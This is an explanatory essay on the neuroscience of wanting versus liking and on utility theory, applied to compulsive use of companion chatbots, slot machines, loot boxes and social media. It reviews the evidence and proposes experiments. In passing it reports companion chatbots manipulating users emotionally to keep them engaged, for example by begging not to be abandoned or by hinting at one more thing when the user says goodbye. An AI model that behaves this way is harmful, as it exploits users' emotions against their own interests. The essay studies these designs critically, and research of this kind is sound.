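# Wanting versus liking in the compulsive use of companion and social chatbots

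## Wanting, liking and the kinds of utility

People sometimes keep pursuing an activity after it has stopped giving them much pleasure. For example, someone might open a companion chatbot (a chatbot built or used mainly for company, friendship, romance or role-play) late at night, find the conversation flat, stop after an hour and open the same app the next evening. The company that runs the chatbot can count the second visit, but the count shows only that something moved the user to come back, not that the user enjoyed the first hour, expected to enjoy the next one, or would on reflection choose to spend an evening that way.

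Neuroscientists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person feels during an experience, from wanting, the motivational pull toward it, and measure the two separately. They usually rise and fall together, which is why everyday speech treats the words as near-synonyms. Decision theorists draw a similar distinction between how much weight an outcome carries in a choice and how good it feels when it arrives. Most of the evidence that one process can change in the brain without the other comes from experiments with rats and sugar, which are very different from a person using a chatbot.

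### Rats, sugar and dopamine

Into the 1990s, most researchers thought dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others, produced the pleasure in food, drugs and sex. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, shared this view at first and meant only to add evidence for it. How hard an animal works for a reward reflects wanting, so they used facial expressions to measure liking. Sweet tastes make human infants lick their lips, and bitter tastes make them gape. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. An experimenter can therefore infuse sugar solution directly into a rat's mouth, so that the rat does not have to seek it, and count the tongue movements and gapes that follow.

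Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a neurotoxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, two forebrain regions that matter for motivation and movement. Rats with such damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they stop eating and drinking, and starve beside available food unless fed artificially. Yet their facial reactions to sucrose and bitter quinine were normal, which is evidence against the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. The reactions were not fixed reflexes, since the rats learned to dislike a taste after aversion training. Diazepam, a drug that makes food more palatable without acting through dopamine, also increased their liking reactions.

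*Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes a follow-up that instead raised dopamine, using electrical stimulation. This quadrupled rats' wanting to eat but did not increase their liking reactions. The null result is informative because the facial measure of liking can go up. *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008) reports that opioid drugs, injected into spots about a cubic millimetre in size, doubled or tripled liking reactions to sugar.

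The clearest separation of wanting from liking comes from Cindy Wyvell's experiments in Berridge's laboratory. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar that came only occasionally. In other sessions they received free sugar together with a cue, a signal associated with a reward. The cue here was a sound or light; for a chatbot user it might perhaps be an app icon or a notification. Wyvell then injected some rats with amphetamine, which makes neurons release dopamine, and others with salt water, and tested them without sugar. The rats kept pressing for a while, and the cue occasionally came on for 30 seconds. According to Berridge and Aldridge, amphetamine quadrupled the surge of wanting that the cue triggered, but pressing between cues did not change. In a related test, amphetamine never increased the rats' liking reactions to real sugar. The drug acted throughout the half-hour session,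 but the extra effort always faded within a minute of the cue's end.

Berridge and Robinson call this form of wanting, which depends on dopamine and is often triggered by cues, incentive salience. They write "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean incentive salience because, unlike ordinary desire, it does not require a conscious goal.

The human evidence is rougher but mostly points the same way. Berridge and Robinson cite studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced people's desire for more cocaine or amphetamine without changing their pleasure ratings. The old "pleasure electrode" cases are harder to interpret. A patient known as B-19, who received brain implants in the 1960s, pressed his stimulation button voraciously and protested when the researchers took it away. Berridge and Aldridge treat him as a case of wanting without pleasure because he was never quoted calling the sensation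 pleasant. But the original report, which they quote, lists feelings of pleasure among the effects, so his case is weak evidence for either interpretation.

### Incentive sensitization

In 1993 Robinson and Berridge combined the dopamine result with the finding that repeated doses of amphetamine, cocaine and other drugs can make the dopamine system more reactive. This change, called sensitization, can last for months or years after the last dose. If dopamine drives wanting, a sensitized user should feel a growing pull toward the drug whenever a cue appears. This lasting increase in incentive salience after repeated exposure, without a matching increase in liking, is called incentive sensitization. If dopamine produced pleasure instead, a sensitized user would enjoy each dose more and could get by on less, which is not what happens in addiction.

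In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a review for the 2025 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain that their theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking. Many people think it also requires pleasure to decline. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances*, for example, summarizes it as wanting that grows while subjective pleasure decreases. Critics have therefore objected that drug users often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree that they do, and accept part of the blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper drew liking as a falling line. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported increasing wanting, while their liking stayed high and stable.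 Wanting and liking can therefore decouple, or stop moving together, in someone who still enjoys the experience. A chatbot user's continued enjoyment doesn't rule out incentive sensitization, nor is boredom alone enough to establish it.

The theory also aims to explain only compulsive use, meaning use that continues against a person's own wish to stop or cut down (a description, not a diagnosis). Many drug users fall outside it. Among people who try heroin, 25–40% become addicted, and many heavy users in their twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge think most of these other users may never have become sensitized. Some theorists deny that addiction is ever compulsive, because addicted people respond to incentives and choose when to use. Robinson and Berridge accept both observations but compare addiction to severe hunger. A starving person can turn down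 food once, or many times, but few could do so every time, and for someone in recovery a single lapse may be enough to cause a relapse.

The 1993 theory did not address whether any of this can happen without a drug. The review suggests that it can, because some people may be so prone to sensitization that it develops through engaging in the activity itself. The support comes largely from brain imaging, in which food, gambling and sexual cues set off unusually strong responses in binge eaters, compulsive gamblers and people in treatment for compulsive sex or pornography use, respectively. These scans compare people who already have the problem with people who do not, so the strong response could have come before or after the heavy use.

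Parkinson's disease provides better causal evidence. Some patients take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes grow into compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or internet use. Other patients crave the dopamine medication itself and take far more than the prescribed dose, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do. In both groups, the change in dopamine came before the compulsive behavior. This shows that dopamine can push a person toward an ordinary activity, but not that an ordinary activity can sensitize the dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge mention one way it might, because uncertainty about whether a reward will follow a cue has sensitizing effects in animals.

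### Four kinds of utility

Economists reached a related distinction by another road. Utility once meant pleasure and pain, as it did for the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It later came to mean whatever weight an economist must assign to outcomes in order to explain a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that the older quantity is measurable and that the two can differ. The distinctions they drew give four terms:

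- **Predicted utility** is how good a person believes an outcome will feel.
- **Decision utility** is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, inferred from what the person does.
- **Experienced utility** is how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it.
- **Remembered utility** is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been.

Their illustration is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he has no preference between the toasters. They therefore have the same decision utility, but his gasps when shocked show that their experienced utilities are very different.

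People with sound memories also misjudge their past. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, patients undergoing a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the whole procedure. The average of the worst moment and the final moments predicted this rating well (a correlation of 0.67). Duration hardly mattered (0.03), though the procedures varied widely in length around a mean of 23 minutes. In a randomized trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for some patients, which added a period of milder discomfort, and those patients remembered the procedure as less bad. A chatbot user who rates a conversation the next morning is also reporting remembered utility. If the same rule holds, an affectionate exchange at the end could raise the rating of an otherwise dull conversation.

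Berridge and Aldridge distinguish two ways a choice can go wrong. In the first, a person expects pleasure and does not get it, so predicted utility was too high and the choice was mistaken but reasonable. In the second, a person chooses something while correctly expecting little from it, so decision utility exceeds predicted utility. Berridge and Aldridge call only this second case "irrational", and they propose incentive salience as the mechanism. On their account, incentive salience is one component of decision utility, alongside conscious, goal-directed desire, and a cue can briefly raise it without changing what the person expects. The late-night user could be in either position, and asking what they expect from the chat just before it begins would help to tell which.

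### A formula for the pull of a cue

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the idea into arithmetic. They began with a standard model of learning in which a cue gradually acquires a value V, the sum of the reward r due now and the value of whatever comes next, discounted by a factor γ (gamma) below 1:

V(now) = r + γ × V(next)

Their change was to let the state of the body rescale the reward term at the moment the cue appears:

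pull(now) = κ × r + γ × V(next)

The factor κ (kappa) stands for states such as hunger, fullness, intoxication or sensitization. At κ = 1, the cue's pull equals its learned value. Above 1 the pull is stronger than the learned value, and below 1, as after a large meal, it is weaker. If the reward immediately follows the cue and nothing comes after it, the formula simplifies to κ × V. The idea that a food cue motivates a hungry animal more than a full one is older than the formula; *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates.

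Suppose a notification has a learned value of 10 because the chats behind it have given 10 units of pleasure on average, and the user expects 10 from the next one. Going to sleep is worth 25. On one evening κ is 1, so the pull is 1 × 10 = 10, and the user goes to sleep. On another evening κ is 4, so the pull is 4 × 10 = 40, and the user opens the app. The chat still gives 10. Decision utility has quadrupled while predicted and experienced utility have stayed at 10, and the user has given up 25 units for 10. Someone who inferred pleasure from this choice would wrongly conclude that the chat was worth more than 25.

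It is unclear what might raise κ in someone using a phone. The tests of the model used rats on amphetamine, rats with sensitized dopamine systems and salt-deprived rats. Stress is a plausible candidate, since Robinson and Berridge list it among the states that strengthen cue-triggered wanting.

The salt experiment shows how quickly the change can happen. Rats learned that a certain tone announced a solution three times as salty as sea water, which they disliked. The researchers then induced a salt shortage overnight, which these rats had never experienced. When the tone next sounded, before the rats had tasted salt again, neurons in the ventral pallidum, which passes on reward signals, fired at least as strongly as they did to the tone for sugar. Multiplying by κ cannot turn a negative value into a positive one, so for such reversals Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ instead. With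 natural logarithms, a learned value of −1.3 and a κ of 5 give about +0.3.

Another experiment bears on whether dopamine increases wanting itself or only makes the animal expect too much reward. Rats heard a tone, then a click ten seconds later, and then received sugar. The tone carried nearly all the information about the coming sugar. But no reward arrives at the tone, so r is 0 and κ has no effect there, whereas at the click r is the value of the sugar. The model therefore predicts that extra dopamine will strengthen the brain's response to the click without changing its response to the tone. If dopamine instead raised expectations generally, the response to the tone should have grown. Recordings from the ventral pallidum matched the model from the first trials, before the rats could relearn anything. The inference holds only if prediction peaks at the tone and wanting peaks at the click,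 an assumption that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Berridge and Aldridge, writing about the same recordings, stop short of calling them final proof.

### Other reasons to come back

Excessive wanting is one of several possible explanations for why someone returns to a chatbot late at night, and usually not the first to consider. Robinson and Berridge themselves say that ordinary motives may fully account for most people's drug use.

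The simplest alternative is deliberate desire, in which the user chats because they expect to enjoy it or have some purpose in it. If the expectation is wrong, experience should correct it. Researchers check for this kind of desire with a devaluation test, in which they make the reward worse and see whether the person then pursues it less. A user acting on expectations should cut back once they know the chats are worse.

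Habit works differently from wanting. Robinson and Berridge retell an anecdote about the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Finishing food had so often preceded a cigarette that he had lit one without noticing while he talked. Such a habit needs a familiar setting and a distracted mind, and it should falter when the person notices it or when something blocks the usual routine. Many researchers now define habit more loosely, as any action that persists after its outcome has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge object that sensitized wanting would persist too, so this test cannot separate the two. Flexible behavior can separate them, because people with addictions find money, suppliers and new tactics every day, which no fixed routine could do. By the same reasoning,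 a user who deletes a chatbot app and then goes to some trouble to get it back is not acting out of habit alone.

Relief from distress is the oldest theory of addiction. In its classic form, people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge grant that many do, but they point out that people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and that some users have only mild withdrawal. For a chatbot, the distress might be loneliness or worry, and it may well have begun before the first conversation. Evidence that people use a chatbot more when they feel bad fits this account, but it also fits incentive salience, because stress can strengthen the wanting that a cue triggers. It is more informative to test whether chatting eases the distress and whether use drops when something else eases it.

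People may also use a chatbot because it benefits them. A tedious conversation can still leave a person better informed, better prepared for a hard talk or less alone. Kahneman and colleagues cautioned that experienced utility is not the proper measure of every human outcome, and low enjoyment does not prove that a user's time is wasted. If benefit explains the use, users who lose access should end up measurably worse off, beyond missing the app for a few days.

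| Explanation | Use should rise when | If the chats get worse and the user knows it | Most telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive salience | a cue appears, above all under stress or excitement | use can continue | the urge exceeds the pleasure the user expects |
| Deliberate desire | the user expects more from the chat | use falls | use follows the user's stated expectations and aims |
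| Habit | the usual time and place come round | use continues for a while | the user starts without noticing and makes no effort to get past obstacles |
| Relief from distress | the user feels worse | use continues as long as the chat still soothes | distress falls during the chat, and other relief reduces use |
| Real benefit | the user has a need the chat can meet | use falls if the benefit shrinks | users who stop lose something that lasts |

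Several of these can operate in one person on the same evening, and researchers cannot tell them apart by measuring only how much people use a chatbot.

### One mechanism for every addiction?

Most reward researchers now accept that liking and wanting are separable. They disagree more about whether one dopamine mechanism can explain addiction in general. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* (Badiani, Caprioli and De Pirro, 2019) compares heroin with cocaine. Rats that took the drugs in the cage where they lived made more high-pitched calls, which researchers read as a sign of pleasure, after heroin than after cocaine. Rats that had to leave their home cage for the drugs made more of these calls after cocaine. People with long histories of using both drugs remembered heroin as better at home and cocaine as better elsewhere.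 Preferences for where to use each drug followed the same pattern. If both drugs were appealing because they boost dopamine, a change of setting should not affect their appeal in opposite ways. Badiani and colleagues add that dopamine may not be necessary for the rewarding effects of opioids.

In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it can, though they concede that this is controversial. Their 2024 review gives the main reasons. Opioids raise dopamine indirectly, by inhibiting the neurons that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. They also produce sensitization, and heroin cues activate the same circuits as cues for other drugs. This is a good answer to the objection that opioids bypass dopamine, but it does less to explain the reversal between home and elsewhere, which Badiani and colleagues found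 no available model could fully explain. The dispute does not undermine the basic distinction between wanting and liking, since the critics use it throughout. The critics do warn that decision utility and experienced utility are broader than Berridge's wanting and liking, because they also include deliberate thought. A high decision utility for chatting is therefore not, by itself, evidence of incentive salience.

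Measurement is the harder problem in applying the theory to people. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* describes the two usual methods, which are observing how much effort someone will make for a reward and asking them to rate how much they want it right now. Effort is useless as a measure when it is also the behavior to be explained, because the same number then stands for both cause and effect. Ratings capture conscious desire, but incentive salience can operate without it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. They insisted that both were placebo and that they were sampling the two equally, but the records showed them choosing the cocaine. Brain scans are of limited help because the most common kind tracks oxygen in the blood, not dopamine. Liking is no easier to measure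 in adults, whose facial expressions reveal it less plainly than a rat's do. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* calls for valid behavioral or bodily markers of liking to use alongside self-report.

Chatbot companies have a lot of data on engagement, such as messages sent, minutes spent and days on which the user returns. All of these data record behavior, so they bear on decision utility. To find a gap between wanting and liking, a researcher also needs at least two measurements from the same person, one of the urge before a session and one of the pleasure during it. Some studies of social media have already used this method.

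## Unpredictable rewards in slot machines, games, feeds and chatbots

People keep playing slot machines even though most of them know that the house wins in the end. Psychologists attribute this partly to the machines' variable-ratio schedule, which delivers a reward after an unpredictable number of actions. Critics have compared social media feeds, and more recently chatbots, to slot machines because their rewards are also unpredictable. If they are right, the unpredictability of a chatbot's replies might make people want to use it more without making them enjoy the conversations more.

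### Two machines with the same payout

Suppose two machines each pay £10 once in every ten presses on average. The fixed machine pays on every tenth press. On the unpredictable machine, each press has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so a player may win twice in a row and then go thirty presses without a win. A press is worth £1 on average on either machine.

While the machines keep giving rewards, people and animals tend to use them differently. On the fixed machine, they pause after each win, because the next press cannot win, and then press quickly until the next reward. On the unpredictable machine, they press fast and steadily, because any press might win, even the one right after a win. An unpredictable schedule can also produce about as much activity as a fixed one that gives rewards more often, according to *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020), which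 describes an app for reporting substance use.

If both machines stop paying without notice, the player on the fixed machine knows by the tenth losing press that something has changed. The player on the unpredictable machine does not, because about 35% of ten-press runs (0.9¹⁰) pay nothing even when the machine works. The chance of 20 losses in a row is 12%, and the chance falls below 5% only at 29 losses. People and animals do persist longer after variable schedules. The classic evidence is in the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner's 1957 book *Schedules of Reinforcement*, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) attributes much of gambling's power over behavior to this persistence.

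But even a player who reasoned perfectly would take longer to give up on the unpredictable machine. Persistence after the rewards stop is therefore weak evidence of incentive salience. It would be better evidence if uncertainty made a cue more attractive than the expected reward can explain.

### Why uncertainty might strengthen wanting

Some animal experiments come close to this, because the animals do not have to do anything to earn the reward. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes a standard procedure in which a metal lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds and food follows, whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the food dish and wait. Others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and sniff or bite it, as if the lever itself had become desirable. When food follows only half of the lever's appearances, sign-trackers typically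 engage with it more, and they release more dopamine. The effect can also last, since rats that began training under high uncertainty kept responding more vigorously to cues, whatever the later conditions.

The theory of incentive salience does not predict that an uncertain reward makes a cue more attractive. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a cue's pull depends on its learned value and on κ. If a certain reward gives a cue a value of 10, the same reward delivered half the time should give it a value of about 5, and κ would have to more than double before the uncertain cue pulled harder. Heck and colleagues discuss possible reasons why uncertain cues pull harder. Unreliable rewards may act as a challenge that releases stress hormones, which mobilize effort and indirectly raise dopamine. Dopamine neurons also respond to the difference between expected and actual rewards, which never settles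 at zero when rewards are random. Or the animal may be searching for information that would make the reward predictable. These explanations are compatible, and only some of them involve incentive salience.

Uncertainty can make a rat pursue a cue more vigorously, yet animals almost never choose an uncertain reward over a certain one. Effort and choice are both used to measure decision utility, but they can give opposite results.

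*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014) describes recordings from monkeys that saw cues for rewards with probabilities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Between the cue and the outcome, dopamine neurons were most active at 50% and least active at 0 and 100%. This matches the variance of an all-or-nothing reward with probability p, which is p × (1 − p). The variance is 0.25 at 50%, about 0.19 at 25% and 75%, and zero when the outcome is certain. Linnet and colleagues also scanned 18 people with gambling disorder and 16 without it while they played a card game. Among those with the disorder, dopamine release was highest in people whose results were closest to an even chance, but the comparison group showed no such pattern. The groups were small, and the scans cannot show whether the difference existed before the gambling problem.

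Linnet also argues that gambling disorder involves more wanting and less liking, partly on the grounds that people who have it show a weaker brain response to wins. This inference is doubtful. If dopamine does not produce pleasure, as Berridge and Robinson's experiments indicate, a weak response in a dopamine-rich region does not show that the win gave little pleasure, so researchers have to ask players how much they enjoyed it.

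### Near-misses

A near-miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Skinner suggested in the 1950s that near-misses encourage people to keep playing. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) tested how near-misses feel and whether they increase the desire to play.

The researchers programmed a slot machine with two reels, each showing the same six pictures. Forty students, who had answered an advertisement asking "Do you enjoy gambling?", played 60 spins each. The student chose a picture on the left reel for 30 spins, and the computer chose for the other 30. The right reel then spun for 2.8 to 6 seconds. If it stopped with the chosen picture on the payline, the student won 50 pence. Each student had 10 wins, 20 near-misses (the picture stopped one position from the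 payline) and 30 full misses. After every spin, the students rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue.

When players had chosen the picture themselves, near-misses pleased them less than full misses did (p = 0.009) but made them want to continue more (p = 0.011). Neither outcome paid anything. Because the same people reported both reactions within seconds, this is an unusually direct case of wanting without liking. The effect depended on players choosing the picture, since near-misses reduced the desire to play when the computer had chosen it. It also came mostly from spins in which the picture passed through the payline and stopped just beyond it.

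Clark and colleagues think that players took a near-miss as a sign that they were getting better at the game. This inference would be sensible in target practice, where an arrow that lands near the bullseye does suggest improving skill, but it is a mistake on a slot machine. A player who makes this mistake wants to continue because they expect to win, so an error in predicted utility can explain the wanting without incentive salience. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody asked the players how much they expected to enjoy the next spin.

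In a second experiment, 15 people played 180 spins in a brain scanner. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, responded to wins, and it responded more strongly to near-misses than to full misses. However, it also did so when the computer had chosen the picture, the condition in which near-misses had made the students less keen to play, so this response cannot by itself explain the rise in wanting. The researchers did not ask about pleasure during the scans, so they could not compare the response with how unpleasant each near-miss felt.

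Later studies provide stronger evidence for the rise in wanting than for the fall in liking. *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* reports a series of online replications in which near-misses again made people more motivated to continue than full misses did. After near-misses, people also started the next spin sooner in a study with 170 participants and raised their bets in another with 172. But they rated near-misses as more pleasant than full misses, the opposite of the 2009 result, and a close replication confirmed this.

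The evidence on whether near-misses keep people gambling is mixed too. In earlier work, people persisted longer when near-misses made up 30% of spins than when they made up 15% or 45%, and Clark and colleagues chose their rate of near-misses partly for this reason. But Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, tested whether near-misses keep pigeons and people responding after the wins have stopped, and found no support for the idea in either species. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes pigeons that tended to avoid the option with near-misses when both options won equally often, although people prefer slot machines with more near-misses. In a preregistered experiment, *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, near-misses increased the reported urge to gamble but did not affect further gambling.

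### Loot boxes, likes and feeds

Many video games sell loot boxes, packages whose contents players see only after opening them. Some items are rarer than others, so a player who wants a particular item cannot know how many boxes it will take, which makes this a true variable-ratio schedule. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, David Zendle and Paul Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 players and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether the boxes encourage problem gambling or attract people who already have gambling problems. It also did not measure enjoyment.

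Chanel Larche and colleagues (2021) asked about something closer to liking in *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses, and Greater Urge to Open More Loot Boxes*. Players found boxes with rarer contents more rewarding, and those boxes gave them a stronger urge to open another. So wanting and liking rose together, as they usually do. The study compared rare contents with common ones, not unpredictable boxes with predictable ones.

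On social media, the reward for posting is other people's approval, which varies from post to post. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. They fitted a model in which a user learns the average rate at which likes arrive and weighs it against the effort of posting. When likes have been plentiful, the user misses more of them by waiting, so they should post again sooner. The timing of the posts fitted this pattern. In an online experiment with 176 participants, the researchers then changed how many likes people received and found that this affected how quickly they posted.

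This is good evidence that likes act as rewards. However, the experiment changed the amount of reward and not its predictability, so it does not show that unpredictable likes work better than predictable ones. The timing of a post also does not show how much pleasure the likes gave, though a person who posts sooner after a popular photograph may simply have enjoyed the response.

Scrolling through a feed differs from posting. Heck and colleagues repeat a common view that endless scrolling and swiping to refresh imitate variable-ratio schedules, but the experiments they review mostly reward animals with food or people with money. A feed also almost always shows something, so the user's uncertainty is about how good the next item will be. Experiments that make people work for TikTok videos come closer to measuring wanting, but they also concern the videos' appeal more than their unpredictability.

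### Chatbot replies that differ each time

M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon applied the slot-machine comparison to chatbots in a 2025 paper for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025), they examined the interfaces of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika, and identified four features that might encourage addiction: unpredictable replies, word-by-word display of text, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable answers. They argued that users cannot know whether they will like the next reply, and that this uncertainty increases dopamine release, as it does with a slot machine. They likened the word-by-word display to a slot machine's graphics.

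Shen and Yoon based this argument on the interfaces and on earlier addiction research, and did not measure anyone's dopamine, urges or use. Other writers have since made the same comparison. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* states that a chatbot's replies resemble variable-ratio reinforcement because any message might bring information, comfort or a solution. This is plausible, but the description could also fit a friend's replies.

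Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. But they answer almost every message, whereas the slot machine in Clark and colleagues' experiment paid nothing on five spins out of six. A chatbot's reward is frequent and varies more in quality than in whether it comes. If a user is satisfied with nine replies in ten, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a little over a third of its maximum. The user would also notice quickly if the chatbot suddenly got worse, because two bad replies in a row would normally have only a 1% chance. On the unpredictable machine, a run of losses had to reach 44 to be that unlikely.

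A chatbot's rewards are less predictable if the user wants something rarer than a satisfactory reply. Someone writing a romance with a chatbot may find most replies adequate and only one in ten moving. If the moving replies are what keeps them writing, they are rewarded on the same unpredictable schedule as a slot machine player. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on what a given user finds rewarding, which researchers cannot learn by inspecting the interface.

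People who describe themselves as addicted to chatbots often emphasize how reliable the chatbots are. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments and concluded that users' dependence was tied to getting exactly what they wanted with very little effort. Slot machines, in contrast, pay out unpredictably. Some chatbot users, however, mentioned an urge to keep trying new story ideas, so curiosity about what the chatbot would write may also have contributed.

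Variable replies are not enough to bring most people back. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Four weeks later, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%). Word games also have unpredictable moments of success, so the study did not test the effect of unpredictability. Participants were also assigned their activity, and people who choose to use a companion chatbot may respond differently.

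### The regenerate button

The button that discards a reply and generates another is the part of an ordinary chatbot most like a slot machine. If one version in five pleases the user, they will need five presses on average but cannot know how many it will take this time. Each press is quick and needs no skill. Writing the message may give the user the sense of control that mattered in the near-miss experiment, and a reply that is almost right could tempt them to press again.

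Chatbots differ from slot machines in two important ways. A slot-machine win can pay for more spins, whereas a user who gets a good reply has what they came for and can stop. A near-miss from a chatbot can also be useful, because the user can see what was wrong with the reply and reword the message to get a better one. Using a chatbot resembles a game of pure chance only when the user keeps requesting new replies to the same message.

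People also press the regenerate button for reasons other than gambling on a better reply. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, quotes a person in a romantic relationship with a chatbot that would suddenly beg not to be abandoned. Sometimes this user comforted the chatbot, and sometimes they regenerated the unwelcome reply to get rid of it, then felt bad, as though they had erased what the companion said. Usage records could help separate these motives by showing whether people press the button more often after replies that are nearly right than after replies that are plainly wrong.

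### Cards, levels and daily rewards

Some companion apps include games of chance. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded scripted sessions on five popular apps and noted design features that might manipulate users. In Linky, users can spend the app's currency to draw cards of varying rarity, a format known as gacha, and can play slot-machine games. Both features use variable-ratio schedules by design. But they are additions to the chat, so a person could be hooked on the cards without caring much about the conversations.

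Other game-like features are more predictable. Linky, Paradot and Replika give users currency the first time they open the app each day. They also assign levels to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". A user who knows which actions raise the level is working toward a goal, like someone filling a loyalty card. Levels are less predictable when the rules are unclear, and in Paradot the researchers saw levels rise suddenly without explanation.

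Rauh and colleagues recorded what the apps contained in November 2025, but their method does not test how users respond. Also, not every technique for holding a user's attention relies on chance. For example, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) proposes that curiosity is the main reason people stay when a companion answers their goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say.

Users also dislike some kinds of unpredictability. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) described updates after which their companion lost its memories and became generic and robotic. This left them unsure whether they could rely on the companion or trust the company. As the near-miss results show, disliking the change does not mean they wanted the companion less. But such an update makes the reward worse for everyone at once, so it is an accidental devaluation test. A company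 could check whether the users who complained most also used the companion less afterward.

### The missing experiment

California legislators once proposed restricting unpredictable rewards in companion chatbots, but no published experiment appears to have varied the unpredictability of a chatbot's replies and measured how much people then used it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a related study, compares people's votes on newly generated answers with their votes on replayed copies of earlier ones to study the effects of response time and gradually appearing text. It therefore examines how answers are delivered rather than how much they vary in quality.

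A direct test would give two groups chatbots whose replies were equally good on average, but one group would get replies of steady quality and the other a mixture of excellent and dull ones. The researchers would ask about the urge to chat before each session and enjoyment during it, and would count how often people came back. Later they would make both chatbots equally dull and see who continued. They would tell users about the change, because otherwise the group used to mixed replies might continue only because it took longer to notice. If the mixed-reply group felt stronger urges and returned more often without enjoying its chats more, unpredictability would have increased wanting without increasing liking. If it also enjoyed them more, the simpler explanation would be that people like surprises.

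## Social media: do heavy users want more than they enjoy?

Some studies of social media come closer to such a test because they measured wanting and liking in the same people. In surveys, people with more problematic use report much stronger urges but little or no extra enjoyment. But when psychologists made people work for time on TikTok, those who felt addicted did not clearly work harder, and they enjoyed the app more than others did. Economists have instead studied what people do when they are paid to leave an app or can limit their own use.

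### Surveys of urges and enjoyment

Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, pooled three online surveys of 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. All 358 answered eight questions about problematic use, such as giving up other activities, failing to cut down and checking social media while driving. A subset of 240 also answered four questions about wanting and four about liking. The wanting questions described urges, such as "a strong desire to check" social media on seeing one's phone. The liking questions included "Using social media makes me happy."

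Problematic use correlated with wanting (0.63) but not with liking (−0.04), and wanting and liking were only weakly correlated with each other (0.22). Wanting explained a further 43% of the variation in problematic use beyond what liking explained. Ihssen and Wadsley offer this pattern as preliminary evidence that sensitized wanting drives problematic use.

The 0.63 correlation is probably too high, because the two questionnaires overlap. One of the eight problem questions asks whether the person has felt "the urge" to use more sites or "a desire" to spend more time on them. Another asks about feeling nervous or restless after not checking for a while, which is close to asking about an urge. People who report urges on the first questionnaire will therefore tend to score higher on the second. These two questions are unlikely to account for the whole correlation, and since the data are public,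 anyone could recalculate it without them. The overlap also can't explain why liking was unrelated to problems.

The liking questions have a different weakness. Participants rate social media in general, so the questions measure remembered utility more than experienced utility. Someone who regrets the time they spend scrolling might give a low rating even if they enjoy it at the time.

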